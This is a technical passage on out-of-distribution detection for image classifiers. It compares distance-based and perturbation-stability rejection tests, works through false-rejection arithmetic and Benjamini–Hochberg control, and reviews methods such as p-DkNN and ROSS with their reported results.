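| Unknown inputs among 10,000 | Unknown inputs caught | Known inputs rejected | Rejections that are right |
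|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (0.1%) | 6 | 500 | 1% |
| 100 (1%) | 62 | 495 | 11% |
| 1,000 (10%) | 615 | 450 | 58% |
| 5,000 (50%) | 3,075 | 250 | 92% |

AUROC and FPR95 are the same in every row because neither depends on how common unknown inputs are. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) describes a similar effect for detectors of AI-generated images. If 1% of images were generated, about 57% of one detector's alerts would be right, compared with 13% for an ensemble that raised false alarms 9.4 times as often.

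Some of the 495 rejections of known inputs may still be useful, because the network may have mislabelled those inputs. The network in Sun and colleagues' experiment labelled 79% of known images correctly. If the test rejected correctly and incorrectly labelled images equally often, about 100 of the 495 would have been mislabelled. Counting these raises the share of useful rejections from 11% to about 30%.

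Even a test that identified every unknown input would not prevent all wrong answers. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) simulated such a test on 27 sets of unknown inputs. The test accepted the classifier's errors on known inputs, and it also rejected many correct answers when the unknown inputs were altered images of familiar classes.

If people review inputs in batches, they can use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to directly limit the average share of rejections that are false. For a batch of $m$ inputs, it finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest p-value is at most $\alpha k/m$, and rejects the $k$ inputs with the smallest p-values. With 10,000 inputs and a limit of 10%, it can reject 100 inputs only if each has a p-value of 0.001 or less, meaning that each looks more suspicious than about 99.9% of known inputs.

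The smallest possible p-value is $1/(n+1)$, so a small calibration set can make such rejections impossible. Hennhöfer and Preisach (2026), in *Beyond Validity*, consider a batch of 1,000 inputs with five anomalies, a calibration set of 1,000 and a limit of 10%. Even if every anomaly scored higher than every known input, the procedure would find only 3% of the anomalies on average, whereas it would find them all if there were ten. In their simulations, scores with the same AUROC could differ by tens of percentage points in the share of anomalies caught, because only the most extreme scores count.

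### Four combinations of stability and distance

The two tests examine different properties, so an input can pass one and fail the other.

| Result | What it suggests | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Stable and near | A typical known input | That the label is right |
| Stable and far | An unknown class, or a rare kind of known input | Which of the two it is |
| Unstable and near | An ambiguous or noisy known input, or an adversarial example | That the label is wrong |
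| Unstable and far | An unknown input near a decision boundary, or a badly corrupted known one | Whether the input belongs to a known class |

A system would normally accept a stable input near the training data, but the label may still be wrong. An image of a dog can pass both tests if its embedding lies among those of cats. A generated photograph or an attack designed to evade the tests can also pass both.

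The other combinations can help a designer choose what to do after a rejection. Ferreira and colleagues argue that if an object belongs to no known class, the fallback should not depend on getting a better answer from the classifier. A stable input far from the training data may be such an object. A second photograph would probably not help, so a person should look at it. An input that is unstable but near the training data may need only a clearer photograph or a backup sensor, if noise caused the instability.

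Adding the two scores would hide these differences. An input that is stable under perturbation but far from its nearest neighbours looks safe on one test and suspicious on the other, so its total may look ordinary. In an example from Magesh and colleagues, unknown inputs raise one score by as much as they lower another, so the sum doesn't change.

### Sharing a limit on false rejections

Suppose each test rejects 5% of known inputs, and the system rejects an input if either test does. If both tests reject exactly the same known inputs, the system rejects 5% of known inputs. If the tests are independent, it rejects 9.75%, and if they never reject the same known input, it rejects 10%. In the example with 10,000 inputs, a 10% rate would produce 990 false rejections instead of 495.

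The simplest way to keep the total to 5% is to give each test a limit of 2.5%. This works however much the tests overlap. The shares can also be unequal, such as 4% for distance and 1% for stability in a system that is unlikely to face attacks. Each test then has a lower limit than it would have alone, so adding a second test helps only if it catches enough inputs that the first one misses.

If the two tests often reject the same known inputs, giving each an equal share of the 5% means that together they reject less than the allowed 5% of known inputs. To avoid this, a designer can take the smaller of each input's two p-values and rank it among the corresponding values for a second calibration set. This gives a single p-value with the usual guarantee, but requires more held-out data.

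Magesh and colleagues propose a rule for combining any number of scores. With two scores and a limit of 5%, it rejects an input if one p-value is at most about 1.7% or if both are at most about 3.3%. The exact thresholds are slightly lower, so that the limit also holds with high probability for the calibration set used. Compared with splitting the limit into 2.5% for each test, the rule requires stronger evidence to reject an input on one test alone, but weaker evidence when both tests agree.

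They tried the rule on a CIFAR-10 network with 11 scores, consisting of a Mahalanobis distance and a GRAM score from each of five layers, plus energy. With false rejections limited to 10%, the rule caught 97.0% to 98.0% of unknown images in each of four collections. Energy alone caught 73% to 81%, and Mahalanobis distance in the penultimate layer caught 83% to 91%. The experiment did not include k-NN distance or a stability score.

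A system could instead reject an input only if it fails both tests. If each test alone rejects 5% of known inputs, the combination would reject at most 5% of them, but it would accept every input that fails only one test, including stable inputs from unknown classes.

### p-DkNN

*p-DkNN* (Dziedzic, Rabanser and colleagues, 2022) extends DkNN so that it can reject an input because its neighbours are ambiguous or too far away. Both checks use embeddings, so the method does not measure stability under perturbation.

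At each layer, p-DkNN finds the nearest stored points and groups their distances by class. It then uses statistical tests to check whether one class is significantly closer than the others, and combines the results across layers. If no class is significantly closer, it rejects the input as ambiguous. A low p-value here is a reason to accept the input, which is the reverse of how conformal p-values are used.

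If a class does stand out, p-DkNN measures the distance from the input to that class's convex hull, the smallest region without dents that contains all the class's stored points. It rejects the input if this distance is too large.

Dziedzic and colleagues first tested the method on a network trained to classify three clusters of points on a plane. They set every method to accept 96.5% of known points. DkNN accepted all unknown points far beyond one of the clusters, while p-DkNN rejected them all by the distance check. DkNN accepted 99.9% of points between the clusters, while p-DkNN again rejected them all. It rejected 53% of these for ambiguity and 47% for distance, so both checks were useful.

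The main image experiments used a simplified version without the distance check, so they did not evaluate the two tests together. The table shows the share of unknown images that each method accepted. The methods accepted about 96% of known images for handwritten digits and about 90% for the other datasets.

| Known images | Unknown images | Softmax confidence | DkNN | p-DkNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
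| Handwritten digits | Printed letters | 20% | 24% | 18% |
| Handwritten digits | Clothing | 7% | 30% | 17% |
| Clothing | Printed letters | 77% | 41% | 41% |
| Clothing | Handwritten digits | 75% | 44% | 16% |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 photographs | 52% | 32% | 38% |
| House numbers | Traffic signs | 55% | 33% | 36% |
| Traffic signs | CIFAR-10 photographs | 17% | 28% | 27% |
| Traffic signs | House numbers | 21% | 31% | 29% |

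p-DkNN accepted the fewest unknown images in three of the eight comparisons, softmax confidence in three and DkNN in two. p-DkNN also accepted 93% of house numbers altered by a PGD attack. Dziedzic and colleagues acknowledge that a strict version of their method can reject 10% of known handwritten digits, although the classifier labels about 99% of them correctly.

### Which test to run first

A k-NN test needs one run of the network and a search through the stored embeddings, which together took Sun and colleagues 10.5 milliseconds per ImageNet image. Running the same network seven times for a stability test would take about 49 milliseconds, and possibly more, because the seven runs in Kalita and Singh's experiments took 8 to 15 times as long as one. However, a stability test doesn't need stored training embeddings.

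Distance is therefore the better test to run first, but the time saved depends on the rule for combining the tests. If either test can reject an input, every input that passes the distance test still needs the stability test. In the example with 10,000 inputs, the distance test rejects 557 and the other 9,443 each need six more runs, so the average falls only from 7 runs per input to 6.7. The no-flip certificate could save more by identifying some inputs whose labels are unlikely to change.

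If the system rejects only inputs that fail both tests, just the 557 inputs that fail the distance test need the extra runs, so the average is 1.3 runs per input.

### Trials of stability with other scores

No published trial appears to combine perturbation stability with k-NN distance. Kalita and Singh measured stability alongside Mahalanobis distance but did not combine the two.

The closest experiment is by Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*. Their method, ROSS, adds random noise to copies of an input and computes an existing rejection score for each copy. It then combines the median score $M$ with the spread $\sigma$, which is the median distance of the scores from $M$:

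$$S = \min(S_{95}, M) + \max(0, M - S_{95})\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\sigma}\right)$$

Higher scores mean an input looks more familiar. $S_{95}$ is the median score that 95% of known inputs exceed, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the bonus for stability. Suppose $S_{95}$ is 10 and $\lambda$ is 1. An input with a median of 12 scores 16 if its spread is 0.5, but only 13 if its spread is 2. An input with a median of 8 scores 8 however stable it is. Stoica and colleagues withhold the bonus from such inputs because some far-OOD inputs have low scores that barely change under noise.

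With this design, stability makes no difference at the usual threshold, $S_{95}$, where an input passes exactly when its median score does, whatever the spread of its scores. The bonus can change decisions only at stricter thresholds, but it can still improve the AUROC, which covers all thresholds.

Stoica and colleagues also tested the median score and the spread separately on a CIFAR-10 network, using a base score that measures how evenly probability is distributed across the classes. Averaged over six sets of unknown images, FPR95 was 54% for the median score and 61% for the spread. The spread did better on house numbers (48% against 60%) but much worse on textures (84% against 54%). A stability measure can therefore catch some unknown inputs that another score misses. ROSS accepts any base score, so a researcher could use k-NN distance, but the spread would then measure the stability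 of the distance rather than that of the label.
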